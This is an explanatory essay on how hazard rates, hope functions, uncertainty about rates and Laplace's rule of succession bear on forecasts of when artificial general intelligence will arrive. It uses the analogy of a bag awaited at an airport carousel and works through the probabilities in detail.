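# Hazard-rate arguments about when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and the analogy of delayed luggage

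## The missing bag and the three chances that waiting changes

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Actuaries use hazard rates to study deaths, and engineers use them to study failing parts. Some forecasters apply them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under uncertainty about AI, notes that people use the term differently. A comment on the essay's Effective Altruism Forum post mentions a years-long debate over whether AGI already exists. Hazard-rate arguments assume that it does not.

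People who count the wait for AGI usually start in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched artificial intelligence as a named field, aiming to build machines that could do what human intelligence does. Seventy years later, people draw opposite conclusions from the wait. Some think AGI must be close because so much of the search is over, while others see the long failure as a sign that AGI is far off or will never be built. The same two thoughts occur to anyone whose suitcase is late, and in that case we can put numbers on them.

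### Five minutes at the carousel

The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie give the example in *The Book of Why* (2018). A passenger has made a tight connection and is waiting at the carousel. There is a 50% chance that the bag made the connection too. If it did, it is equally likely to come out at any moment during the ten minutes of unloading. If the bag has not appeared after five minutes, the chance that it was on the plane falls to 1/3.

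Pearl and Mackenzie credit the example to Conrady and Jouffe, whose software textbook, *Bayesian Networks & BayesiaLab* (2026), states the assumptions behind it. In their version, a gate agent gives the 50% chance that the bag made the flight, and a baggage handler says that the plane carried 100 bags and that ten come out each minute. Loading and unloading have shuffled the bags thoroughly, so the passenger's bag, if it was on the plane, is equally likely to be in any batch of ten. Conrady and Jouffe also assume that nobody loses luggage inside the destination airport, so a bag that was on the plane is certain to reach the belt.

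Suppose twenty passengers are in this position, ten with bags on the plane and ten without, and one passenger collects a bag each minute. After five minutes, five have gone home and fifteen are still waiting. Five of those fifteen will get their bags, so each has a 1/3 chance.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, does the same sum with probabilities. Multiply the prior (the probability before the evidence) by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, then divide by the total probability of the evidence. A bag on the plane has a 50% chance of not having appeared by minute five, and a bag left behind has a 100% chance of not having appeared:

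(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3

Halfway through the unloading time, the chance that the bag will arrive has fallen by only a third of its original value, as Merrouche and Wuillemin point out in *Where is my Bag ?*, which reworks the example as a computer notebook. The chance falls slowly at first and then faster. The first empty minute lowers it from 50% to 47%, and the tenth lowers it from 9% to zero. It stays higher for longer if the passenger starts out more confident. With a prior of 80%, Kjellerstrand's *Where is my bag? in Picat* gets 2/3 after five minutes and 4/9 after eight.

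Pearl and Mackenzie use the bag to explain a point about causes that also matters for AGI. Whether the bag is on the belt depends on two independent things, whether it was loaded and how much time has passed. A passenger who has spent nine minutes in the washroom without looking at the belt should still put the chance that the bag was loaded at 50%. Merrouche and Wuillemin's model gives the same figure, but it gives 23% for someone who has watched the belt for seven minutes without seeing the bag. The evidence is the bag's absence during a period when it could have come. If the belt did not start moving until minute five, the first five minutes provide no evidence.

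### Density, survival probability and hazard rate

Three quantities describe the timing of a bag that is on the plane, with *t* for the minutes since unloading began.

The density *f*(*t*) is the chance per minute that the bag comes out at time *t*, as it looks before the wait begins. In the example this is 1/10 per minute throughout. The survival probability *S*(*t*) is the probability that the bag has still not come out by time *t*. It starts at 1 and falls steadily to zero: *S*(*t*) = 1 − *t*/10. The hazard rate is the first divided by the second:

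*h*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) / *S*(*t*) = 1 / (10 − *t*)

Dividing by *S*(*t*) excludes the cases in which the bag has already come. The hazard rate is 1/10 per minute at the start and 1/5 per minute at minute five. It rises without limit as minute ten approaches, because a bag that was on the plane but has not yet come out has almost no time left to do so.

The density is easily mistaken for the hazard rate. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) gives an illustration from a Graham Greene novel. Six party guests are to take turns pulling crackers from a barrel. One cracker may contain a bomb, but the bomb may also be a hoax. One guest rushes to go first because she thinks the odds will never be so good again. If the chance of a real bomb is 50%, every place in the queue carries the same 1/12 risk before the game begins, so she gains nothing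 by hurrying. But if the first five crackers prove harmless, the sixth guest faces a risk of 1/7. The 1/12 risk for each place corresponds to the density, while the hazard rate corresponds to the next guest's risk, which takes into account the doubt about the bomb and rises with each harmless cracker.

The passenger at the carousel has a similar doubt about the plane. Write *p* for the prior that the bag is on it. There are two ways for the belt to have produced nothing by time *t*: the bag was left behind, or it is on its way. The survival probability that the passenger actually faces adds them together:

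*G*(*t*) = 1 − *p* + *pS*(*t*)

At minute five, *G*(*t*) is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, or fifteen passengers out of twenty. The chance that the bag is on the plane, given that it has not appeared, is *pS*(*t*)/*G*(*t*). The hazard rate from the passenger's point of view is *pf*(*t*)/*G*(*t*), which equals that chance multiplied by *h*(*t*). As the wait goes on, the chance that the bag is on the plane falls while *h*(*t*) rises.

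### Three chances

A traveller who asks "Is my bag more likely to come now that I have waited?" could be asking about any of three chances, all conditional on the bag not having come yet. The first is the chance that the bag ever comes. The second is the chance that it comes before a fixed time, such as minute ten. The third is the chance that it comes in the next interval, such as the coming minute.

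In the example, the chance that the bag ever arrives falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after five minutes of waiting without it. The chance that it arrives by minute ten does too, since every bag on the plane is out by then. But the chance that it arrives in the next minute rises from 1/20 to 1/15, because one of the twenty passengers still gets a bag each minute while fewer of them are left waiting.

| Minutes waited | Chance of ever (same as by minute ten) | Chance by minute seven | Chance in the next minute |
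|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10/20 (50%) | 7/20 (35%) | 1/20 (5%) |
| 1 | 9/19 (47%) | 6/19 (32%) | 1/19 (5.3%) |
| 5 | 5/15 (33%) | 2/15 (13%) | 1/15 (6.7%) |
| 8 | 2/12 (17%) | past | 1/12 (8.3%) |
| 9 | 1/11 (9%) | past | 1/11 (9%) |

The minute-seven column shows that the chance of the bag arriving by a fixed time can fall while the chance of it arriving within the next two minutes rises. At minute five, "by minute seven" and "within two minutes" are the same event, with a chance of 2/15. Since the start of the wait, the chance by minute seven has fallen from 7/20 and the chance within two minutes has risen from 2/20, so two passengers could disagree about whether hope is rising or falling and both have their arithmetic right.

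Falk and her co-authors found the pattern in daily life. The geneticist Raphael Falk was expecting a telephone call from his Dean between ten and eleven in the morning. He was examining fruit flies, which he had to put to sleep a bottle at a time, and an interruption would let them wake up and escape. By half past ten no call had come, and he felt it was becoming less likely to come at all. Yet he also grew more nervous about putting the next batch to sleep. Falk and her co-authors show that both feelings were sound, because the chance that the call would ever come was falling while the chance that it would come in the next interval was rising.

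Their standard problem is a search for a letter that has an 80% chance of being somewhere in a desk with eight drawers. After four empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk falls to 67%, while the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 17%. After seven empty drawers, both chances are 33%, since the next drawer is the only one left. They report a similar pattern in marriage statistics from several societies, for ages of about 18 to 30. People who stay single for several years become less likely ever to marry, but their chance of marrying within the coming year rises for a while.

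### What non-arrival alone can do

The bag's failure to arrive can never, by itself, raise the chance that it will ever arrive or the chance that it will arrive by a fixed date. This is true however the hazard rate changes, so the fall in these two chances does not depend on the belt being steady.

The proof needs only the survival probability *G*(*t*), worked out at the start of the wait with every doubt included. *G* begins at 1 and can fall or stay level, but it cannot rise, because an event that has happened stays happened. Take a fixed date *d*. Given that nothing has come by an earlier time *t*, the chance that the event comes by *d* is

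1 − *G*(*d*) / *G*(*t*)

The numerator is fixed. As *t* increases, the denominator never rises, so the fraction never falls and the chance never rises. The same argument works for the chance that the event ever happens, with *G*(*d*) replaced by the limit of *G* as time goes to infinity, which is 1 − *p* for the bag.

Waiting rules out only the early arrivals. Every possibility in which the event misses the date is still open, so together they make up a larger share of what remains.

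The chance stays the same only if the event could not have happened during the period, as in the minutes before the belt starts, or if the person waiting is certain of the outcome. Falk and colleagues illustrate certainty with the Sherlock Holmes story in which the detective deduces that one of six plaster busts hides a pearl. A thief smashes the earlier busts and Holmes breaks the last one. Because Holmes is sure of his deduction, the empty busts don't lower his confidence, and for him the chance that the pearl is in the next bust rises from 1/6 to 1. The traveller who says that the bag must come soon reasons the same way, and is correct if he knows that the bag was on the plane. Someone who initially gave Holmes's deduction a 50% chance of being right would give it only 1/7 by the last bust.

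The chance that the bag arrives in the next interval can rise or fall as you wait. For an interval of length *w* it is 1 − *G*(*t* + *w*)/*G*(*t*), and both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction change with *t*. With the steady belt, the chance rises. Suppose instead that six of the ten bags on the plane come out in the first minute and the other four follow at one a minute. The chance in the next minute is then 6/20 at the start and 1/14 after one minute, a drop from 30% to 7%, after which it rises slowly to 1/11. The chance rises if the hazard rate of a bag on the plane grows fast enough to outweigh the growing doubt that the bag is there.

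The word "alone" limits the proof to a passenger who learns nothing except that the bag has not come. Conrady and Jouffe continue their story with a colleague on the same itinerary, who picks up his suitcase while the passenger is still waiting. Because the colleague's suitcase made the connection, the passenger decides to stay at the carousel until the last piece. The colleague's suitcase is new evidence about the loading, and it can raise the chance that the passenger's bag will ever arrive, even as the minutes go by.

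### From the bag to AGI

In the analogy, the bag is AGI, the belt is the research that would deliver it, and the rate of delivery is the hazard rate. The plane can stand for two different things.

On one reading, the bag being on the plane stands for AGI being feasible, so *p* is the probability that people can build AGI at all, and a bag that missed the plane never comes. The wait since 1956 then counts against feasibility to the extent that research during those years could have produced AGI if AGI were possible. Someone who thinks research had no realistic chance of producing AGI before, say, 2010 should disregard the earlier decades, like the minutes before the belt starts.

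On the other reading, the plane is the present approach to AI. This approach relies heavily on giving ever more computing power to large language models (LLMs), systems trained to predict text. A bag that missed this plane may come on a later flight, which stands for a different approach. *Views on when AGI comes*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, tentatively claims that humanity does not yet have enough of the significant ideas that AGI would require. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, October 2025) gives a second-hand figure that around three quarters of AI experts do not think scaling up LLMs will lead to AGI. The figure covers only the present approach, so these experts may still expect AGI from a different one.

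Another approach may deliver AGI if the present one cannot, just as a missing bag may arrive on a later flight. Let *q* be the probability that this happens if the present approach cannot deliver AGI, and *L* the current probability that the present approach will. The chance that AGI ever arrives is then *L* + (1 − *L*)*q*. With *q* at 80% and the carousel's numbers for *L*, five minutes without the bag lowers *L* from 50% to 33%, but lowers the chance that AGI ever arrives only from 90% to 87%. Most of the lost probability moves to later dates. Disappointment with the present approach is thus a much better argument against AGI arriving soon than against it ever arriving. The wait for the present approach has also been far shorter than seventy years, because OpenAI released the first of its GPT language models in 2018.

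The proof applies to AGI on either reading. Suppose that a forecaster in 1956 had given a 5% chance to AGI by 1970, 30% to AGI by 2026 and 60% to AGI by 2040. If AGI has not arrived in 2026 and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the chance by 2040 has fallen from 60% to (60 − 30)/(100 − 30), or 43%. But the chance within the next fourteen years has risen from 5% in 1956 to the same 43%. Without other evidence, then, the long wait cannot have made AGI by 2040 more likely. It may have made AGI within fourteen years more likely, but this depends entirely on which dates the forecaster originally thought plausible.

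The analogy is weakest at the baggage belt, because nobody can give an AGI forecaster the equivalent of the total number of bags. The passenger can ask a baggage handler, and knows that there are 100 bags, that ten come out each minute and that unloading ends at minute ten. The chance that the bag arrives in the next minute rises because of that knowledge, above all because the passenger knows when unloading ends.

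## When waiting makes arrival in the next interval more likely

The passenger's rising chance of seeing the bag in the next minute is one case of a general pattern, which Falk and colleagues describe with two formulas they call hope functions. The formulas apply to any search through a fixed number of equally likely places. They show how large the rise can be and how much smaller it is when the searcher doubts that the object is in any of those places.

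### The hope function

Let *n* be the number of places to look and *L*₀ the chance, before the search begins, that the object is in one of them. After *i* failures, *n* − *i* places remain. An object in one of the *n* places had a chance of (*n* − *i*)/*n* of escaping the search so far, and an object somewhere else was certain to escape it. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the search ever succeeds:

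chance of ever = (*n* − *i*)*L*₀ / (*n* − *iL*₀)

The object is equally likely to be in any of the remaining places, so dividing by *n* − *i* gives the chance that it is in the next one:

chance in the next place = *L*₀ / (*n* − *iL*₀)

With *n* = 8 and *L*₀ = 0.8, the formulas give the previous section's figures for the desk. After four empty drawers, the two chances are 3.2/4.8 = 2/3 and 0.8/4.8 = 1/6. After seven, both are 0.8/2.4 = 1/3.

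Each failure shrinks the denominator of the second formula without changing the numerator, so the chance in the next place always rises. How much it rises depends on *L*₀. Between the first drawer and the last, the chance grows eightfold for someone who is certain that the letter is in the desk, but only about threefold for someone who starts at 80%. For someone who starts at 10%, it barely rises, from 1.25% to 1.37%.

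### What people expect

Falk and her co-authors tested whether people sense these two changes. They questioned 61 students in Massachusetts, 36 of them psychology undergraduates and 25 in their last year of high school. Some questions were about the desk. Others were about two tourists who reach a bus stop at 11:30 at night, when 60% of the city's bus routes are still running. If their route is still running, the bus is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight.

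Each student answered one desk problem and one bus problem. One problem was about the long run, such as whether the bus would come before midnight, and the other was about the short run, such as whether the letter was in the next drawer. One of the two asked for numbers, and the other asked only whether the chance had gone up, gone down or stayed the same.

According to the formulas, the chance that the bus comes before midnight falls from 6/10 to 5/9, 3/7 and 1/5 after 5, 15 and 25 minutes of waiting. Over the same waits, the chance that it comes in the next five minutes rises from 1/10 to 1/9, 1/7 and 1/5.

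No student gave a correct set of numbers for either problem, but more got the direction of change right. Of the 61 students, 35 said the long-run chance falls and 27 said the short-run chance rises, but only 12, about one in five, said both. An earlier pilot with 42 law students in Jerusalem, which used different stories, had the same success rate.

Most errors came from holding one number fixed. In 43 of the 122 answers, students kept the long-run chance at its starting value. If the letter still had an 80% chance of being in the desk after seven empty drawers, the last drawer would have an 80% chance of containing it, but the true figure is 33%. In another 38, students kept the chance per drawer at 10%, which makes the long-run chance fall much too fast, to 10% after seven empty drawers. Some students treated 80% or 60% as certainty, and others replaced those figures with 50%.

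Falk and her co-authors suspect that statistics lessons were partly to blame. All the students had been taught about the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of tails makes heads more likely on the next toss. They had learned that earlier tosses of a fair coin are no evidence about the next one, and some applied the lesson to the desk. It doesn't apply there, because an empty drawer is evidence about where the letter is.

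One other student, in Jerusalem, solved both problems by adding two imaginary places to the eight drawers, which gave the researchers an idea for teaching the problem. They described a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, and a letter that was certain to be in one of the ten. The chance that the letter is in an unlocked drawer is still 80%, but now the student can find the later chances by counting drawers. After four drawers turn out to be empty, six remain, four of them unlocked, so the long-run chance is 4/6 and the short-run chance is 1/6. In a group of 54 students given this version, a third gave correct numbers. In a second group of 109, 44% were correct for the long run and 67% for the short run.

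None of these 163 students went on to solve the bus problem. The same device would solve it, but it requires an odder story, in which the bus is certain to come by 12:20 and the tourists give up at midnight. Falk and her co-authors think this was too much to expect of the students.

People's answers to a questionnaire may also differ from what they would do. A commenter on *hope function*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong that also applies the idea to yearly checks for AI, asks whether students who answered fifty-fifty would bet at those odds on a bus arriving at 11:59. In an experiment reported in *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, people waiting for rewards were about three times as likely to give up when the delays were heavy-tailed, with a few very long ones, as when every delay within a window was equally likely. That is sensible, since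 a long wait suggests more waiting to come when delays are heavy-tailed, whereas it brings the reward closer when they are equally likely. But the researchers attribute the difference to the higher rate of reward in the heavy-tailed condition, so it is only loose evidence that people track the hazard rate.

### When the hazard rate rises and when it falls

The hope function needs equally likely places. For other waits we can use the hazard rate from the passenger's point of view, where *p* is the prior that the bag is on the plane, and *f* and *S* are the density and the survival probability for a bag that is:

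*r*(*t*) = *pf*(*t*) / (1 − *p* + *pS*(*t*))

Over a short interval, the chance of arrival is roughly *r* multiplied by the length of the interval. To find out whether *r* is rising, differentiate it. The slope of *S* is −*f*, so the quotient rule gives

*r*′(*t*) = *r*(*t*) × [*f*′(*t*)/*f*(*t*) + *r*(*t*)]

Since *r* is positive, it rises exactly when *f*′/*f* + *r* is positive.

At the carousel, *f*′/*f* is the proportional change per minute in the flow of bags, and *r* is the proportion of the waiting crowd that collects a bag and leaves each minute. If the flow drops by 5% a minute while the crowd shrinks by 7%, more bags arrive per waiting person and everyone's chance improves. If the flow drops faster than the crowd shrinks, everyone's chance gets worse. De Iorio, Heinecke and colleagues (2025) derive an equivalent rule for a different statistical problem in *Singularities in Bayesian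 Inference*. They illustrate the possible patterns with human deaths, where the hazard rate falls in childhood, stays about level in adult life and rises in old age.

If the bag is equally likely to come at any moment in a known window, the density is flat, so *f*′ is zero and *r*′ = *r*². The hazard rate therefore rises whenever *p* is above zero. For a window of *T* minutes, the hazard rate is *p*/(*T* − *pt*), which is the hope function with minutes instead of drawers.

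If bags arrive unevenly, the hazard rate can fall even when the passenger knows when the last bag will come. For example, bags might come quickly at first and then more slowly, so that the probability density of arrival falls in a straight line to zero at minute ten. For a passenger who is certain that the bag is on the plane, the hazard rate still rises throughout. For one who is initially 90% sure, it rises from 0.18 per minute to 0.30 shortly before minute seven, then falls to about 0.17 by minute nine. For one who is initially 50% sure, it falls from the beginning.

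If the window has no end and a bag that is on the plane has a constant hazard rate λ, its chance of arriving in the next minute stays the same however long the passenger has waited. The density *f* then shrinks at the rate λ, so *f*′/*f* is −λ. The overall hazard rate *r* is λ multiplied by the current chance that the bag is on the plane. Any doubt that the bag is on the plane makes *r* smaller than λ, so *f*′/*f* + *r* is negative and the overall hazard rate falls throughout the wait.

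If *p* is 1/2 and a bag that is on the plane takes five minutes to arrive on average, λ is 0.2 per minute and *r* starts at 0.10 per minute. After five minutes without the bag, the chance that it is on the plane has dropped to 27%, and *r* has dropped to about 0.054. When arrival times were spread evenly, the same five minutes raised *r* by a third, from 0.05 to 0.067.

Falk and colleagues describe a search that behaves this way. An absent-minded professor looks for a letter in her desk but immediately forgets which drawers she has opened, so she may open the same one again. Each empty drawer makes it less likely that the letter is in the desk but doesn't reduce the number of drawers left to try. With eight drawers and *L*₀ at 0.8, the chance of success on the next try falls from 10% to 8.8% after four failures and 7.6% after seven. For a methodical searcher, it would rise to 17% and 33%.

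### Does a failure in research leave fewer places to look?

Economists have modeled research with both patterns. In *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (2023), a project is either good or bad. A good project produces a breakthrough at a constant rate for a given amount of effort, and a bad one never does. The longer the researchers work without a breakthrough, the less likely they think it is that the project is good, and the chance of a breakthrough in the next month falls too.

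Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, model research as a methodical search, using malaria as their example. After Alphonse Laveran discovered in 1880 that a parasite causes the disease, researchers had to find out how it passes from one person to another. A failure to find the parasite in soil might mean that their methods could not detect it anywhere, in which case every other experiment would fail too. But if the methods did work, the failure ruled out soil and made transmission by water or mosquitoes more likely.

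In Benkert and Letina's model, at most one project can succeed, and every project is equally likely to be the one. Each failure makes every remaining project more likely to succeed, as in the desk example. They prove that a rational researcher who begins such a search never gives up, even though the remaining projects become more expensive without limit. In the models with a single project that may be good or bad, the researcher eventually becomes too pessimistic and stops.

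However, as costs rise, the researcher who never gives up tries fewer projects in each period, and eventually almost none. Her chance of success in the next year therefore shrinks towards zero, even though her chance of success on the next project keeps rising. The hope function is based on the number of places searched, so it applies to years only if the search keeps up its pace.

AI research differs from searching a desk because nobody has a complete list of the approaches that might work, and new ideas keep adding to it. An approach that fails can also succeed later. Neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, fell out of favour with researchers more than once before more data and computing power made them succeed. To the extent that researchers return to old ideas, they are like the absent-minded professor reopening drawers. The inference that AGI is "due" would be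 sound if the search were methodical, but it is the gambler's fallacy if the hazard is constant.

Someone who estimates the chances correctly must still decide when to stop waiting, and that depends on costs. In *Baggage Claim* (2012), a column published by INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, the analyst Harrison Schramm asks when a traveller should leave the belt and queue at the claims desk. Leaving too early wastes time in the queue and risks theft of the bag, while staying too long wastes time at the belt if the bag is lost. For a bag worth $170, time worth $100 an hour, a belt that runs for 20 minutes and a theft risk of one bag an hour, Schramm finds that the traveller should stay the full 20 minutes. The answer changes only if the bag is nearly worthless, the traveller's time is very valuable or loss is very likely. He puts the rate of loss in the United States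 below 1%. If 1% of bags are lost and the rest arrive evenly over the 20 minutes, a traveller still waiting after 19 minutes should give the bag an 83% chance of being on the plane.

### The argument for imminence

A forecaster who wants to argue from the long wait to an early arrival needs the methodical search with a known end. Applied to AGI, the argument has four premises:

1. People can probably build AGI.
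2. If they can, research will produce it by some latest date.
3. When the search began, every year up to that date was equally likely to be the year of arrival.
4. Research could have produced AGI in any year since 1956, and has not.

If all four are true, AGI is more likely to arrive in the coming year than it was, at the start of any earlier year, to arrive in that year, and the chance will keep rising until the latest date. This reasoning is valid, and it also justifies the passenger in watching the belt more closely at minute nine. The chance could still be low, however. The table covers three possible latest dates, assuming for each that the search began in 1956 with a 90% chance that AGI would arrive by that date.

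| Latest date | Chance in the first year (1956) | Chance in the next year (2026) | Chance of ever (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 1.1% | 5.3% | 53% |
| 2056 | 0.9% | 2.4% | 73% |
| 2156 | 0.45% | 0.7% | 85% |

In every row, seventy years of waiting have raised the chance that AGI arrives in the next year. But even if the latest date is 2036, only ten years away, that chance is about 5.3%. If AGI had still not arrived by 2035, with one year to go, the chance would be 10%, because the forecaster would by then have lost most of the initial 90% confidence that AGI was coming at all. With the same latest date, a forecaster who started at 50% would now give AGI only a 1.1% chance of arriving in the next year.

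The forecast for next year also depends heavily on which latest date the forecaster chooses. Choosing 2036 gives a probability eight times as high as choosing 2156, and the wait so far gives no reason to prefer either date. An AGI forecaster also has no equivalent of a baggage handler who could say what the latest date is.

The best candidate for a substitute is the human brain, which shows that matter can produce general intelligence. This is a good reason to accept that AGI is possible, but it doesn't indicate when AGI will arrive. If human ingenuity is certain to produce it within a couple of centuries, that sets a latest date of a sort, but one so distant that the yearly chance is below 1% and has risen by only about half since 1956.

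A forecaster who only suspects that AGI will arrive by a certain date has weaker grounds for expecting it as that date approaches than one who knows it will. Similarly, a passenger might be certain that the bag is on the plane but think unloading equally likely to take ten minutes or forty. The hazard rate rises from 6% per minute at the start to nearly 17% just before minute ten. If the bag has still not come at minute ten, unloading must take forty minutes, and the rate drops to 3%. The passenger was right to grow more expectant before then, but that expectation depended on a ten-minute limit that turned out not to apply.

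Medical statisticians face the same problem when they study patients who may or may not have been cured. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, use the passenger's survival formula, with cured patients in place of the bags that missed the plane. They explain that nobody can tell a cured patient from one who will relapse late unless the study lasts beyond the latest time at which relapses happen. In a leukaemia trial that followed patients for more than seven years, the last year or more brought no deaths, relapses or failed treatments, which suggests that the period of danger was over. When Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cut the same data off at one year, patients were still relapsing or dying, with no sign that the danger was ending. Doctors can look for the end of the danger period in this way because they have already seen many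 patients relapse, whereas nobody has yet seen AGI arrive.

If there is no date by which AGI must arrive, and some doubt that it ever will, the yearly chance of AGI cannot rise for ever. If that chance stayed above any fixed level, such as 1%, for ever, AGI would be certain to arrive eventually. The yearly chance could still be rising now, for example because researchers are working faster than before. But evidence of a rise would have to come from the research, since the absence of AGI after seventy years is equally compatible with a falling yearly chance.

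## When the rate is unknown, waiting lowers the chance of arrival soon

If AGI has a constant hazard rate but a forecaster doesn't know how high it is, the forecaster's estimate of the yearly chance of arrival should fall as the wait goes on. A high rate would probably have produced AGI by now, so each year without it makes low rates more plausible.

The passenger was averaging over two hazard rates, a constant positive rate if the bag was on the plane and zero if it wasn't. A forecaster who is certain that AGI will arrive one day also has to average over rates, as long as more than one is plausible.

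### Fast and slow projects

Suppose a project has either a 10% or a 1% chance of success each year, and the two rates are equally likely. We can track how the chances change over time by imagining 200 such projects, 100 fast and 100 slow, and removing each one when it succeeds.

| Years of failure | Fast projects left | Slow projects left | Chance of success in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 5.5% |
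| 10 | 35 | 90 | 3.5% |
| 30 | 4 | 74 | 1.5% |
| 70 | 0 | 49 | 1.0% |

If a project hasn't succeeded after ten years, the chance that it is a fast one has dropped from 50% to 28%. After seventy years that chance is close to zero, so the estimated chance of success in the next year is almost as low as a slow project's. The estimate falls even though each project's actual yearly chance of success stays the same.

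The same thing happens with any collection of hazard rates. Write *h̄* for the average hazard rate among the cases still waiting. Its rate of change is

*h̄*′ = (mean change in the individual hazard rates) − (variance of the individual hazard rates)

where both terms cover only the cases still waiting. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it appears because the cases with high rates leave first. A case with hazard rate *h* loses its share of the group in proportion to *h* − *h̄*. This lowers the average hazard rate by the mean of *h*(*h* − *h̄*), which is the variance.

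In the example, each rate is 4.5 percentage points from the initial average of 5.5%. The variance is 0.045², or about 0.002, so the average should fall by about 0.2 percentage points in the first year. Counting projects gives the same result. After a year, 90 fast and 99 slow projects remain, so the chance of success in the next year is 5.3%.

When every individual hazard rate is constant, the first term is zero. A variance can't be negative, so the average never rises, and it keeps falling as long as the rate remains uncertain.

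In 1963, the statistician Frank Proschan used this effect to explain a puzzling pattern in failures of jet aircraft air-conditioning systems. Each plane's failure rate was roughly constant, but in the pooled records the rate declined with time since the last failure, as if the equipment improved with use. The pooled rate declined because most of the long gaps between failures came from the planes with better systems.

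In 1979 James Vaupel, Kenneth Manton and Eric Stallard applied the idea to human deaths. The frailest people tend to die first, so the death rate of an ageing generation rises more slowly than each member's risk. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the same ambiguity affects data on how AI agents fail at long tasks.

An engineer can check Proschan's explanation by looking at each plane separately. The same arithmetic applies to AGI, but there is only one wait. The fast and slow cases are possibilities the forecaster considers, and nobody can look up which one is real.

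The average hazard rate can fall even if every individual rate is rising. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) applies this to the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last longer still. Ord shows that the tendency also arises with constant or increasing hazard rates if their size is uncertain, although many people think it requires a declining rate.

Suppose the fast and slow rates both grow by 2% of their own value each year. At the start, growth adds about 0.1 percentage points a year to the average rate, while the variance subtracts 0.2. The average falls for about 33 years, to 2.2%, and then begins to rise, because nearly all the fast projects have succeeded by then and too little variance remains to offset the growth.

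### A smooth range of rates

A forecaster usually considers more than two rates possible. Statisticians often describe this uncertainty with a gamma distribution, which spreads probability over all positive rates. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and gives each rate λ a weight proportional to λ^(*a*−1)e^(−*b*λ). The average rate before any waiting is *a*/*b*.

A case with hazard rate λ has a chance of e^(−λ*t*) of lasting *t* years without the event. Multiplying the two expressions gives another gamma distribution, with *b* + *t* in place of *b*. The average hazard rate after *t* years of waiting is therefore

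*h̄*(*t*) = *a* / (*b* + *t*)

The variance is *a*/(*b* + *t*)², which is exactly the speed at which *a*/(*b* + *t*) falls, as the identity requires.

We can think of the starting belief as equivalent to having seen *a* events in *b* years. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 20, the estimate starts at 5% a year, halves after twenty years and falls to 1.1% after seventy. A forecaster with more evidence for the same 5%, such as *a* = 10 and *b* = 200, would still estimate 3.7% after seventy years. A long wait therefore lowers a forecast more when the forecaster started with less evidence.

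### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace's rule of succession is the best-known method for a forecaster who knows nothing about the rate. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced it in the eighteenth century when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow. He treated the past as a series of trials with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely before the first trial.

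To derive the rule for a run of failures, picture the unknown chance as a mark placed at random on a ruler that runs from 0 to 1. Each trial drops a pin at random on the ruler, and succeeds if the pin lands to the left of the mark. After *n* failures, there are *n* pins on the ruler, all to the right of the mark. In the order from left to right, the next pin is equally likely to take any of *n* + 2 places, because it can land before or after each of the *n* + 1 points already there. Only the leftmost place is a success, so

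chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (*n* + 2)

The chance that the next trial fails is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If it does, the chance that the one after it also fails is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. When we multiply these fractions for *m* trials, everything cancels except (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). Hence

chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials = *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* describes how people apply the rule to AGI, using only the number of years of research without success. After seventy such years since 1956, the rule gives a 1/72 chance, or about 1.4%, that AGI will arrive in the next year. The chance is 10/81, or 12.3%, over the next ten years, and reaches 50% over the next 71. Because the rule implies that AGI will eventually arrive, it supports expecting a long wait but not doubting that AGI will ever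 come.

The rule gives much stranger figures for the start of the wait. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. According to *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events because the first figure is so high. Tom Davidson rejects the original rule for AGI on similar grounds. His model of AGI timelines uses a generalised version, as Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains.

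*Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects to treating all chances of success as equally likely. On that assumption, a chance below 0.0001 is as likely as one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. But many processes rarely succeed, and it is hard to think of a reason to expect a chance in the second range.

### How long is a trial?

The history of AI research has no natural division into trials. Treating each year as a trial is a convention, and other choices give different probabilities. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrate this with two imaginary seismologists whose region has had no earthquake in ten years of observation. Ada counts the decade as one failed trial and gives a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. Byron counts each year as a failed trial and gives a chance of 10/21, or about 48%, for the same period.

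Ada and Byron disagree because they started with different beliefs without noticing. Before seeing any data, Ada would have put the chance of an earthquake in a given decade at 1/2, and Byron would have put it at 10/11.

Because the wait for AGI has already been long, the choice of time unit has little effect on the forecast for the next ten years. Counting decades gives an 11.1% chance of arrival, counting years gives 12.3%, and counting days gives 12.5%. But switching from years to days raises the chance that AGI would have arrived in the first year from 1/2 to 365/366. The agreement about the next ten years therefore doesn't support the rule, because counting days also implies that AGI was nearly certain to arrive by 1957.

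Sevilla and Erdil remove the dependence on trial length by making the trials ever shorter. Divide each year into *k* trials, and the chance of at least one success in the next *t* years, after *T* years of failure, is *kt*/(*kT* + *kt* + 1). As *k* grows, the 1 stops mattering, and the result is

chance of arrival in the next *t* years = *t* / (*T* + *t*)

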